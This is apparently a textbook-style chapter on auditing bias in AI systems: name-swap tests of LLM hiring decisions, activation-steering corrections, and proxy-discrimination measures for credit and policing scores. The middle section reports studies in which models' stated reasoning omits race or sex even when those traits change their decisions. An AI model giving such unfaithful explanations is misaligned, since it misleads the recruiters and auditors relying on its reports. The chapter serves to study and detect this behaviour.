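With Russian and Chinese included, the correlations range from 0.74 to 0.98. These are high, although at 0.74 the synthetic scores account for only about 55% of the variation in the natural ones. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the two sets of scores are similar in size. If every synthetic score were half the natural one, the correlation would be perfect, but the synthetic test would understate every bias by half.

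Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the original names in the natural sentences with a placeholder and had GPT-5.1 rewrite some of the sentences to remove other clues, such as gender or place. GPT-5.1 also wrote all of the synthetic sentences, so its edits may have made the two sets more alike. The rewriting also removed some of the complications that make real text difficult to test with.

Even so, it makes sense that synthetic sentences work fairly well here, because the bias is already in the language model and a sentence only has to bring it out. In lending or policing, the bias is in the records a model will learn from, and invented records can't show what a particular bank's clerks did. The correlations therefore support using synthetic text to test a finished model, but they don't show that synthetic records can replace real ones for training a model or checking a correction.

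Most of the names belong to politicians, countries and companies, so the agreement might be weaker for names that signal an ordinary person's race or sex. Elbouanani and colleagues also used short sentences, and they say it is unclear whether longer documents would strengthen or weaken the biases. We therefore don't know how far such results apply to a model that reads a whole CV.

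## Can a language model pass a simple bias test and fail a realistic one?

Some employers now use general-purpose language models, such as GPT-4o or Claude, to read applicants' CVs and recommend whom to interview. These models learn from enormous amounts of text instead of one employer's files, so an auditor can't search the training data for that employer's past mistakes. Researchers test the models' decisions instead, and the results depend heavily on what the prompt contains besides the CV. Several models that treated Black and white applicants almost equally in a simple test stopped doing so when researchers added a description of the company to the prompt.

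### From invented applicants to invented prompts

A *paired test* submits two cases that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic and compares the decisions. Economists used it on employers long before anyone used it on language models. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, some under typically white names such as Emily and others under Black names such as Lakisha. The CVs with white names got about 50% more callbacks (roughly 9.7% compared with 6.5%). A later experiment with 83,000 applications to large American companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employer.

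Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted this method to 14 language models. They gave each model a job posting and an invented candidate, asked whether to invite the candidate to a phone screen, and repeated the question with a different name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of Black and white names. Only pairs with different answers affect the result:

gap = (pairs where only the white name gets a "yes" − pairs where only the Black name does) / all pairs

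For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, these counts were 953 and 443, a gap of 510 out of 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names.

A small gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, changed its answer in 15% of pairs (3,643), but about four-fifths of these changes cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3 percentage points in favour of Black names. Many of the changes may have had little to do with race, but those applicants would still have gained or lost an interview because of their names.

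The test relies on a name signaling race or sex and nothing else that matters. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, point out that names also suggest education, income and citizenship. Using many names for each group limits the influence of any one name, but it doesn't help if the typical names of two groups also suggest different social classes.

Both applicants in a name-swapped pair have the same qualifications, so the test can't detect a disadvantage that comes from the rest of the CV. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, removed names and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications. GPT-4o still gave a passing score to 76.6% of Asian applicants and only 59.3% of Native American applicants, a ratio of 0.77, which is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths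 rule. Swapping names could not have revealed this difference, because the names had been removed. The difference could come from qualifications, from proxies elsewhere in the CV, or from both. Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, a hiring software company, so they have an interest in their finding that its own product had much smaller differences.

### When a warning seemed to be enough

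Early paired tests suggested that adding a sentence or two to the prompt could remove most of the bias. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues wrote prompts for 70 hypothetical decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or offer someone a job. They filled in each one with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which made 9,450 prompts. In a second version, they stated the age but signalled race and gender only through a name.

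They measured differences in log-odds because percentages can hide a preference. If a model already outputs "yes" 95% of the time, a favoured group can gain at most 5 percentage points. On their scale, a score of 1 corresponds to a rise from a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%.

Without a warning, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when the prompt indicated them only through a name. Of the two most successful warnings, one told the model that discrimination was illegal, and the other asked it to decide as if the description contained no protected characteristics. These warnings lowered the average score to about 0.15, and the new decisions still correlated with the original ones at about 0.92.

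A score of 0.15 would raise a 50% chance to about 54%, so the warnings didn't make the model completely neutral. Tamkin and colleagues also noted that they used paragraph-long descriptions, whereas people might give a model full CVs or medical records.

### Adding an employer to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether warnings still work when a prompt contains more of the details an employer might include. They gave the models 111 real CVs from IT workers, with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or white man or woman. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and four open models, which anyone can download: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3.

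Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a warning from Tamkin and colleagues, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them
- an instruction to look for hidden assumptions and for unnecessary requirements that might exclude protected groups
- a long statement on fair hiring, which warns against favouring any group even with good intentions

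The realistic version added the employer's name, sometimes a location, and text about the company's culture from the careers pages of Meta, General Motors or Palantir. Some prompts also described a job with more than 200 applicants and ten interviews, and told the model to accept only people in roughly the top 10%.

The table shows the difference in interview rates between Black and white applicants, averaged over the four instructions. Every measurable gap in the realistic settings favoured Black applicants.

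| Prompt | Models | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, yes or no | Four open models | Under 2 points |
| With Meta's description, yes or no | Four open models | Up to 11 points |
| With Meta's description, yes or no | GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 to 9 points |
| With Meta's description, reasoning before the answer | The same three | No measurable gap |
| The same, plus the selectivity rule | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash | The gap returns |

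The largest average gap in any setting was 12 points, and some combinations of model, company and instruction reached 15. Gaps between women and men followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller, and they favoured women. The last row uses an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the selectivity rule.

Asking for reasoning before the answer therefore isn't a reliable fix. An employer could test a prompt, find no gap, and then create one by adding a sentence about how competitive the job is. Averaging over the four instructions also hides differences between them. For example, the third might lead a model to excuse a missing qualification more readily for an applicant from a protected group, which the second and fourth rule out.

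The results of the simple and realistic tests differ partly because of how many applicants the models accepted. In the simple setting, the open models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. Mistral accepted 87% in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, while its gap rose from about 2 points to 11. On the log-odds scale, a 2-point gap around 87% is equivalent to about 4 points around 40%. The lower acceptance rate could therefore have doubled Mistral's gap, but most of the increase must have another cause.

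### Explanations that leave out the cause

A recruiter may not catch such a bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched them for words related to race and gender and had GPT-4o review them. They found no explanation that mentioned race or gender, even in settings with clear gaps between groups.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, with its built-in reasoning turned on and a looser rule that allowed 20 interviews. Its interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black applicants and for women. Changing the name and pronouns changed the decision on 63 CVs, and again none of the explanations mentioned race or sex.

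In one case, the model assessed the same CV, which described about 20 years of government and military IT work, under two names. It recommended interviewing Tamika Williams, writing that "the core IT skills are transferable", but rejected Todd Baker, citing a "lack of modern tech company experience". Either explanation would look reasonable on its own, so the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many such pairs.

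A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because a model may give a borderline applicant different answers on different runs even under the same name. The stronger evidence is the overall gap in interview rates, which this random variation shouldn't produce.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for influences on a model's decisions that its explanations omit. One language model reads some applications and suggests features that might matter, such as gender or writing style. Another writes two versions of each application, with and without the feature. The method reports a feature if it changes decisions more often in one direction than the other and if the explanations cite it in no more than 30% of the changed cases. In a test with planted biases, the method found 34 of 40 hidden ones and correctly excluded all 40 that the model stated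 openly.

On the CVs from Karvonen and Marks, this method found gaps of about 3 to 5 points that the models didn't mention in their reasoning before answering. It also found that the model QwQ-32B favoured applicants who spoke Spanish by 4 points, although the job description didn't ask for any language. Nobody had thought to test for this preference. In a small follow-up with four other models, Spanish mostly had a larger effect than French or German, so the preference may be partly about ethnicity.

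Models differ in how often their explanations mention a given feature. One feature related to race came up in 67.5% of Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary explanations and only 6% of GPT-4.1's. But a mention doesn't prove that the feature affected the decision, since some of Grok's explanations described an applicant's background as irrelevant to a loan.

The problem also occurs outside hiring. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models sometimes answer "yes" both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to the reverse, and give a plausible argument each time. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* tested five models for 11 kinds of bias and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was mostly below 0.6. Biased reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but its absence is only weak evidence that the answer is unbiased.

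### Correcting the model from inside

Since warnings failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Karvonen and Marks looked for a pattern in these numbers that distinguishes Black from white applicants, and another that distinguishes women from men. They adjusted each layer in four steps:

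1. **Average each group.** They ran the model on short descriptions from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset and averaged the activations for each group, such as Black and white applicants.
2. **Find the direction between the averages.** They subtracted one average from the other. They then divided each number by how much it usually varies, so that a few very variable numbers wouldn't dominate, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
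3. **Find the midpoint.** They calculated where each group's average lies along u, and took the point halfway between them, b.
4. **Shift every activation to the midpoint.** When the model read a new CV, they replaced each activation v with v − (v·u − b)u, where v·u is the position of v along u. They made this change for both race and sex, at every word and in every layer.

A simplified case with two numbers shows the effect. Suppose the direction for race is u = (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 20 and 10 along it, so the midpoint is 15. The same CV produces these activations under two names:

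| | Black name | White name |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (13, 14) | (7, 6) |
| Position along u | 19 | 9 |
| Shift needed | −4 | +6 |
| **New activation** | **(10.6, 10.8)** | **(10.6, 10.8)** |

After the shift, the rest of the model can't distinguish the two applicants. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a name can affect them in other directions, so some difference may remain. Setting the position to zero would be simpler, but zero is far from both groups in this example, and such values may never have occurred in a real model. When Karvonen and Marks tried setting it to zero in the Gemma-3 models, the models were so badly damaged that they couldn't give valid answers.

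With the midpoint correction, gaps were usually under 1 point and always below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks also tested a proxy for race. They removed names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges, and the correction reduced this gap too, although it was derived from descriptions that didn't use colleges to signal race. Colleges also differ in prestige and location, but the reduction suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

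Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma-3 model and 3.7 for the smaller one. In the simple hiring test, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points.

In the realistic test, however, the smaller Gemma-3 model's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't explain the whole 13.5-point rise. Raising white applicants' rate to close a 12-point gap would add only 6 points to the average, and raising men's rate to close the gender gap would add at most another 6. The correction probably also made this model more likely to accept applicants from every group.

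An employer can use this method only with a model whose internal calculations it can change. This excludes the commercial models in the study, which customers access over the internet.

### Do the models copy past discrimination?

Whenever a realistic prompt produced a gap in Karvonen and Marks's tests, it went against white or male candidates, which is the reverse of what we would expect if language models simply copied the history of hiring. They suspected that diversity statements on Meta's careers page were responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size when they deleted them.

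Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences in the same direction in hiring, loans and university admissions. They counted 22 unmentioned preferences for women and none for men, and 21 for minority groups and none for the majority. Many of these 43 results come from testing one model for the same preference in different ways, so they aren't all independent. For instance, four of the 22 preferences for women come from Claude Sonnet 4 in the hiring task.

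The explanation may lie in how developers train these models. They first train a *base model* to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) studied 29 models using invented candidates for 177 occupations. The table compares the models that had this further training with human employers in earlier experiments.

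| Rate of positive decisions | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 4% higher | 13% higher |
| Black compared with white candidates | 32% lower | 9% higher |
| Disabled compared with other candidates | 41% lower | 6% lower |

Wang and colleagues could compare a model with its own base version in ten cases. Further training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the penalty for disability about 2.5 times as large. This is good evidence that the later stage of training matters. But that training also made qualifications count 3.4 to 4.5 times as much. Base models hardly responded to anything in a candidate's profile, so we can't conclude from their small gaps that they had learned no prejudice. Relative to the effect of qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew only somewhat, and the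 disability penalty shrank.

Age bias also follows the traditional pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten open models with their base versions and found that further training made them 3.6% less likely to choose older applicants. The models also agreed with one another more often, which raised the share of applicants they consistently rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of the greater agreement probably came from recognising the same strong candidates, but older applicants did worse with nearly all of the models, so applying elsewhere would help them less.

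In most of these tests, models therefore don't copy historical bias about race and sex, but they may still copy it about age and disability. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that the reversal may occur because the people who rate a model's answers during training have different preferences from the general public, or because the model overgeneralises from examples meant to counter racism and sexism. Arcuschin and colleagues also mention overcorrection, but stress that they have no direct evidence for it.

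A preference for women or Black applicants is still unequal treatment of people with the same qualifications. Employers also can't rely on it to offset bias elsewhere in hiring, because a small change to the prompt can create or remove it.

### Other tests, other results

Studies differ on which groups models favour. In Gao and colleagues' tests, which used a prompt with no warning against bias, GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. The 13 models released since 2024 either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap for race or sex.

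Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models. The later pattern is well supported, but the evidence for the earlier one comes from GPT-3.5 alone. Claude 2.0 is also from 2023, and Tamkin and colleagues found that it already favoured women and people who weren't white. The companies' training methods may therefore matter as much as the year a model was released.

Keita and colleagues asked models to estimate a salary instead of choosing whom to interview. They made 12 versions of 2,484 CVs and gave them to five models, each in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men. But men and women also had different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman.

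To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues swapped the descriptions for 300 CVs and tested four of the models again. With the same description, a man's name, title and pronouns significantly raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. Where this effect was clear, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the original gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

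A model can produce these results and still prefer women in interview decisions. Women earn less than comparable men, so a model may estimate lower salaries for them because it is predicting what employers pay. An employer who used that estimate to set an offer would reproduce the pay gap. The study appeared in November 2026 but used older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5.

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where women hold only about 11% of managerial positions. They converted 60 American CVs into the standard Japanese format and submitted each under 12 pairs of male and female names. The five models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. CVs with female names scored an average of 0.16 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10. The difference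 was significant for every model except Llama.

An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender lowered this gap from 0.16 points to 0.14, a change small enough to be due to chance. This result agrees with Karvonen and Marks' doubts about warnings, but it comes from a single instruction, and different wording might work better. A gap of 0.16 points would rarely change a decision unless many applicants were close to the cutoff.

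Removing the names almost eliminated the gap, which was inevitable because the male and female versions were then identical. But GPT-4o unexpectedly refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name. Even without a name, a real CV also contains other clues to sex or race, just as a dataset does after the sex or race column is deleted.

### What the "realistic" prompts leave out

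Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that their realistic prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions. The prompts specified mid-level IT roles at Meta but listed no required skills or experience, so the model could treat the same military career as valuable in one case and unsuitable in another. Clear requirements might reduce the gaps. But Arcuschin and colleagues included a description of a software engineering job and still found differences, so requirements alone may not be enough.

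The selectivity rule also differed from real selection. A recruiter with 20 interview slots compares applicants and stops at 20, whereas the model judged each CV separately, with no record of how many it had already accepted. Under the rule that allowed 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39% of applicants. Asking it to rank all the applicants together could produce a larger or smaller gap.

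None of these paired tests of language models includes a human recruiter or follows applicants to an interview or a job. Audits of hiring tools in use cover real applicants, but they can't compare each one with an otherwise identical applicant who has a different name. An employer could combine the two approaches by adding pairs of invented applicants who differ only in name to its own screening system, with the prompt, job description and cutoff it normally uses. It would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the prompt or the model.

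Such a test should look beyond the average gap, especially if one model writes a summary for another to judge. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts mostly stayed the same, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, with the largest differences in a small share of summaries. When another model used the summaries to make hiring decisions, those decisions changed in both directions. If changing the names on 100 applications takes interviews away from eight applicants and gives them to eight others, the measured gap is zero even though the outcome changed for 16 people.

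## How can one test whether a model's rule works through a proxy?

With a language model that reads whole CVs, an auditor can often do little more than change a CV and compare the answers. A model that scores borrowers or defendants from a table of columns is easier to examine, because it has a fixed list of inputs and sometimes a formula short enough to take apart. Three questions about such a model are easy to confuse:

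- Could the inputs reveal the protected characteristic?
- Does the model use that information?
- Would the output change if somebody changed the proxy?

The answers can differ for the same model, and each question needs different evidence: the data, the model's formula, or an account of what causes what.

### What the inputs could reveal

An auditor can first measure proxy strength, the AUC with which a separate model predicts race or sex from the inputs. This measurement does not use the model under audit, so the auditor does not need access to it. For the same reason, every model with those inputs gets the same result, even one that gives everybody the same score.

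An example adapted from *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between revealing and using. A city has four districts of equal size, two entirely white and two entirely Black. One white district and one Black district are suburbs. In every district, half of the applicants are keen to get a loan and half are only mildly interested. Three banks use postcode in different ways.

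| Bank | Approves | White approval rate | Black approval rate | Uses race through postcode? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone in the white districts | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| 2 | Everyone in the two suburbs | 50% | 50% | No |
| 3 | Keen applicants in white districts, mildly interested ones in Black districts | 50% | 50% | Yes |

Proxy strength is 1.0 for all three banks because postcode reveals everyone's race. The demographic parity difference detects unfairness at Bank 1 but can't distinguish Bank 2 from Bank 3. Bank 3's approval rates look fair only because it offers loans to Black applicants who are unlikely to take them, while refusing every Black applicant who is keen to borrow.

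*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) calls the same two ideas "proxy capacity" and "proxy use". The distinction matters in practice because policymakers may expect companies to find and remove strong proxies, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* points out. A rule that banned postcode for its proxy strength alone would treat Bank 2 and Bank 3 alike.

A low AUC is better evidence against a proxy than a high AUC is for one, but because AUC is an average, it can miss a value that reveals the group membership of a few people. Suppose a column records membership of a women's professional association, to which 2% of women and no men belong. The column's AUC for sex is only 0.51, yet everyone with a "yes" is a woman, and a flexible model could treat those women differently. *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, whose author works at the lender Upstart, therefore proposes checking each column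 for its most revealing value or range of values. The test flags a column if the group makes up at least a threshold share, T, of the people in any such range.

The threshold has to depend on the group's size. If T were 95% for everyone, a group that makes up half of the data would need evidence of strength 19, meaning that its members are 19 times as likely as other people to fall in the range. A group that makes up 3% would need evidence of strength 614. To require the same strength B for each group, the paper sets

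T = B × π / (1 − π + B × π)

where π is the group's share of the data. With B at 19, the threshold is 95% for the larger group and 37% for the smaller one.

The auditor also has to decide how narrow a range can be. If each range holds one person, some range will always be 100% female. Even with five people in each, a group that makes up 20% of the data will fill a given range by chance about once in 3,000 times, so a column with 10,000 ranges would probably trigger a false alarm. Wide ranges avoid this but mix small clusters of one group with other people. The test also checks only one column at a time, so it would miss the proxy in the town where north-south and east-west position reveal a person's group only when combined.

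A local test shows which values of a feature reveal a protected trait. The length of someone's credit history reveals age mainly at the extremes, since no 25-year-old has a 40-year history. A lender could cap the length used in the model and keep much of its ability to predict repayment.

### Taking the model apart

To find out whether a model uses a proxy, Datta and colleagues look for a part of its calculation that is closely associated with a protected characteristic, such as race, and also influences the output. They require both because a part strongly associated with race may have no effect on decisions, and an influential part may have nothing to do with race.

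They measure association with

association = 1 − [H(part | group) + H(group | part)] / H(part, group)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term in the square brackets is how uncertain the part's value remains once you know someone's group, and the second is the reverse. The result is 1 if each reveals the other completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

Counting both directions prevents a detailed input from scoring highly just because it encodes race along with much else. In the four-district city, a person's postcode determines their race, but their race only narrows their postcode to two districts, so postcode as a whole scores 0.5. The narrower question "Is this a white district?" scores 1, and "Is this a suburb?" scores 0.

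A part's influence is the probability that the decision changes when one replaces its value for a person with its value for another person drawn at random, keeping the rest of the calculation the same. For Bank 3, the part that checks for white districts takes a different value half of the time, and each difference reverses the decision. Its influence is therefore 0.5 and its association is 1, so the test flags Bank 3. Bank 2's calculation has no such part, but a lax threshold could still flag the bank because postcode itself has an association of 0.5 and affects every decision.

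The model has proxy use if some part of it reaches both an association threshold ε and an influence threshold δ. The search algorithm calculates the association and influence of each part of the formula and lists the parts that reach both thresholds. A person then decides whether each use is acceptable.

Datta and colleagues examine the formula as written because they proved that no definition based only on how outputs respond to inputs can have four desirable properties. For example, replacing race with a perfect predictor of race shouldn't make proxy use disappear, but in the combined function the proxy's effect can cancel out. Under their method, however, two formulas that always give the same answers can get different verdicts, so a company that wanted to hide a proxy could rewrite its model. They say that the method assumes cooperation.

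On Adult, they trained a decision tree without the sex column. The tree's first split used the column that lists husbands and wives, and this split was both influential and closely associated with sex. They also examined the promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an American lawsuit over firefighters' exams. The complete rule had an association with race of 0.044, while its branches for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Part of a rule can thus be a stronger proxy than the whole rule, though with 118 firefighters the difference could easily be due to chance.

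The algorithm can miss a proxy that consists of many weak pieces scattered through a formula, because it mostly tests single expressions. It also becomes too slow for large models. Linear models allow a more thorough search.

### A linear score worked by hand

A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results: score = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₙXₙ. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a *component* as any sum that takes between 0% and 100% of each of these terms. For a component P and a group variable Z, the two measures become

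association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) × Var(Z))

influence = Var(P) / Var(score)

Var (variance) measures how much a quantity varies between people, and Cov (covariance) measures how much two quantities vary together. Association here is the square of the ordinary correlation.

Take an invented credit score with three inputs, all scaled to a variance of 1, as is the group variable:

score = 2 × (changes of address) + 2 × (use of payday lenders) + 3 × (debt relative to income)

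The first two inputs each have a correlation of 0.5 with the group, and their correlation with each other is 0.25. Debt is unrelated to the group and to the other inputs. Both thresholds are 0.3.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with group | Association | Influence | Proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/19 = 0.21 | No |
| Payday lenders | 4 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 4/19 = 0.21 | No |
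| Debt | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9/19 = 0.47 | No |
| **Addresses + payday lenders** | **4 + 4 + 2 = 10** | **2** | **4/10 = 0.40** | **10/19 = 0.53** | **Yes** |
| Complete score | 19 | 2 | 4/19 = 0.21 | 1 | No |

The extra 2 in the pair's variance is twice the covariance of the two terms (2 × 2 × 2 × 0.25). The pair is more strongly associated with group membership than either input is, because the variation the inputs share comes from group membership, while the rest partly averages out. Adding debt weakens the association enough that the complete score also passes, so an auditor who checked each input and then the final score would find nothing. Common explanation tools can mislead in the same way because they usually rate inputs one at a time.

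The algorithm searches for the most influential component whose association is at least ε. If each component is drawn as an arrow, a longer arrow means more influence, and a smaller angle to the group's arrow means a stronger association. The target is then the longest arrow within a cone around the group's direction. In this example, the algorithm would keep both suspect inputs and add about 61% of the debt term, which raises influence to 0.70 and lowers association to exactly 0.30.

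Finding the most influential proxy exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so Yeom and colleagues also solve an easier version that overestimates influence. If the easier version finds nothing, the model has no proxy at the chosen thresholds. If it finds a component, the auditor has to calculate that component's actual influence, because the result may be a false alarm.

They argue that their test is stricter than demographic parity. Suppose a police department tries to fix a discriminatory risk score by lowering the scores of some Black people at random until the group averages match. The score now satisfies demographic parity, but the people the department didn't pick still have their old scores, and the original discriminatory component remains in the formula.

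### Two law-enforcement datasets

Yeom and colleagues first examined Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police score for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting as attacker or victim. The score has eight inputs, including age, gang membership and earlier arrests for violence. They had the scores of 290,085 people but not the formula, so they trained a linear regression to approximate it. The regression accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores, so their test could miss a proxy that affects the other 20%.

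| Association with race of at least | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest influence found | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Yeom and colleagues consider these proxies weak, and the proxies for sex were even weaker. But they advise against thresholds much above 0.05, because association is a squared number and can look deceptively small. If two groups are equally large and the component follows a bell curve in each, an association of 0.05 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63.

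The complete score always has an influence of 1, so its association must have been below 0.01, or the search would have returned it in the first column. Some of its components were more closely associated with race than the score itself, largely because of gang membership. When Yeom and colleagues treated gang membership as an *exempt* input, one whose use is justified, no remaining component had an association above 0.033. Business necessity is a related defence in law. But police decide whom to record as a gang member, so exempting this input means trusting their decisions.

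The second dataset, Communities and Crime, describes 1,994 American communities. Yeom and colleagues removed the columns that measure race directly and trained a regression on the remaining 90 to predict violent crime. Their group variable was the percentage of Black residents minus the percentage of white residents. The proxies were strong. A component made from 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 with this variable and an influence of 0.34 on the predictions, while the highest association for any single input was 0.73. Exempting any one input made little difference, because others could take its place.

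Yeom and colleagues also report that the model amplified the data's bias, since the group variable had an association of 0.48 with recorded violent crime and 0.65 with the model's predictions. Some increase is normal, however, because predictions leave out the random variation in crime rates and therefore follow the inputs, and hence race, more closely.

Another of their findings, a component with an influence of 14.5, needs similar care. Influence can exceed 1 because inputs may cancel each other out. If a regression gives weights of +10 and −9 to two nearly identical columns, the first term has about 100 times the variance of the two terms combined. Large opposing weights are common when a regression has many overlapping inputs, and they may reflect an unstable formula more than any effect on the communities it scores.

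### If somebody changed the proxy

Association and influence describe a model and a dataset as they are. A causal test asks what would happen to the output if the proxy were different and everything that depends on it changed too. Nobody can assign people a race in an experiment, but one can picture changing an address or the name on a form. For this reason, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, separate a characteristic from its proxies and define discrimination through the proxies. A model with output R has no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′,

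P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The expression do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p for everyone and letting the consequences follow. This differs from comparing people who already have p with those who already have p′, since the two groups may differ for reasons other than the proxy.

To work out the consequences, one needs a *causal graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Suppose a college scores applicants from their exam result and the half of the city they live in:

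- race → district
- race → exam result
- district → exam result
- district and exam result → college's score

Northern schools are better, and living in the north adds 10 points to a student's exam result. The college's formula is score = exam result + w × north, where "north" is 1 for northern applicants and 0 for the rest. If the college ignores district, w is 0, but moving a student to the north would still raise the score by 10 through the exam. Only w = −10 makes the score independent of district. In the general linear case, the condition is

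λ_P + λ_X × β = 0

where λ_P and λ_X are the model's weights for the proxy and the other input, and β is the proxy's effect on that input. Deleting the district column would therefore leave the discrimination in place, because the college needs the column to cancel the effect.

This definition permits race to affect the exam result by other routes. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, in which any influence of race is acceptable unless it passes through a designated proxy. In the opposite, sceptical viewpoint, any influence is suspect unless it passes through a variable accepted as legitimate. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as legitimate will find little wrong with those figures.

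Now suppose that northern schools are no better than southern ones, but wealthy families tend to live in the north and pay for tutors. The college's file has no column for wealth, so it could look the same as before, with northern students 10 points ahead. But moving a student north would not change the exam result, so the right value for w is 0. A college that used −10 would be penalising people for a northern address.

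So the same records support two opposite corrections. Kilbertus and colleagues note that calculating the effect of such a change from observed data generally requires a causal graph. Using Hardt and colleagues' pair of situations, they also prove that no measure based only on joint figures can determine in general whether a model is discriminatory from the sceptical viewpoint. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) also says that both definitions require a valid graph. An auditor could support the graph with outside evidence, for instance from a lottery that assigned students to northern schools.

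A paired test, which changes only the name or address on an application, needs no graph, but it measures only the proxy's direct effect on the output. In the first version of the college example, with w at 0, a paired test on district would find no effect and miss the 10 points that come through the exam.

If a proxy affects no other input, removing it is enough to satisfy the definition. A first name probably comes close to meeting this condition, since it seldom changes someone's income or debts. But with the name removed, the model can still infer race or sex from other columns, and the causal test won't detect this unless somebody has labelled those columns as proxies too.

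### Does an input get its weight from race?

A simple test that falls between the formula-based tests and the causal one needs only a regression. The auditor trains the model once without race and once with it, then checks how much each input's weight changes. If an input loses all its weight when race is added, it was predicting the outcome only through its association with race, and so it meets the Federal Reserve's narrow definition of a proxy.

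Suppose that, among defendants of the same race, those with a previous conviction are 20 points more likely to miss their court date than those without one. Among people with the same record, Black defendants are 12 points more likely to miss it than white defendants. Of 100 Black defendants, 60 have a conviction, as do 20 of 100 white defendants. Black people then make up 75% of those with a conviction and 33% of the others, a difference of about 42 points. Without the race column, a conviction's weight becomes

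20 + 12 × 0.42 = 25 points

The extra 5 points are a proxy effect. They apply to everyone with a conviction, including white defendants, but they affect Black defendants three times as often.

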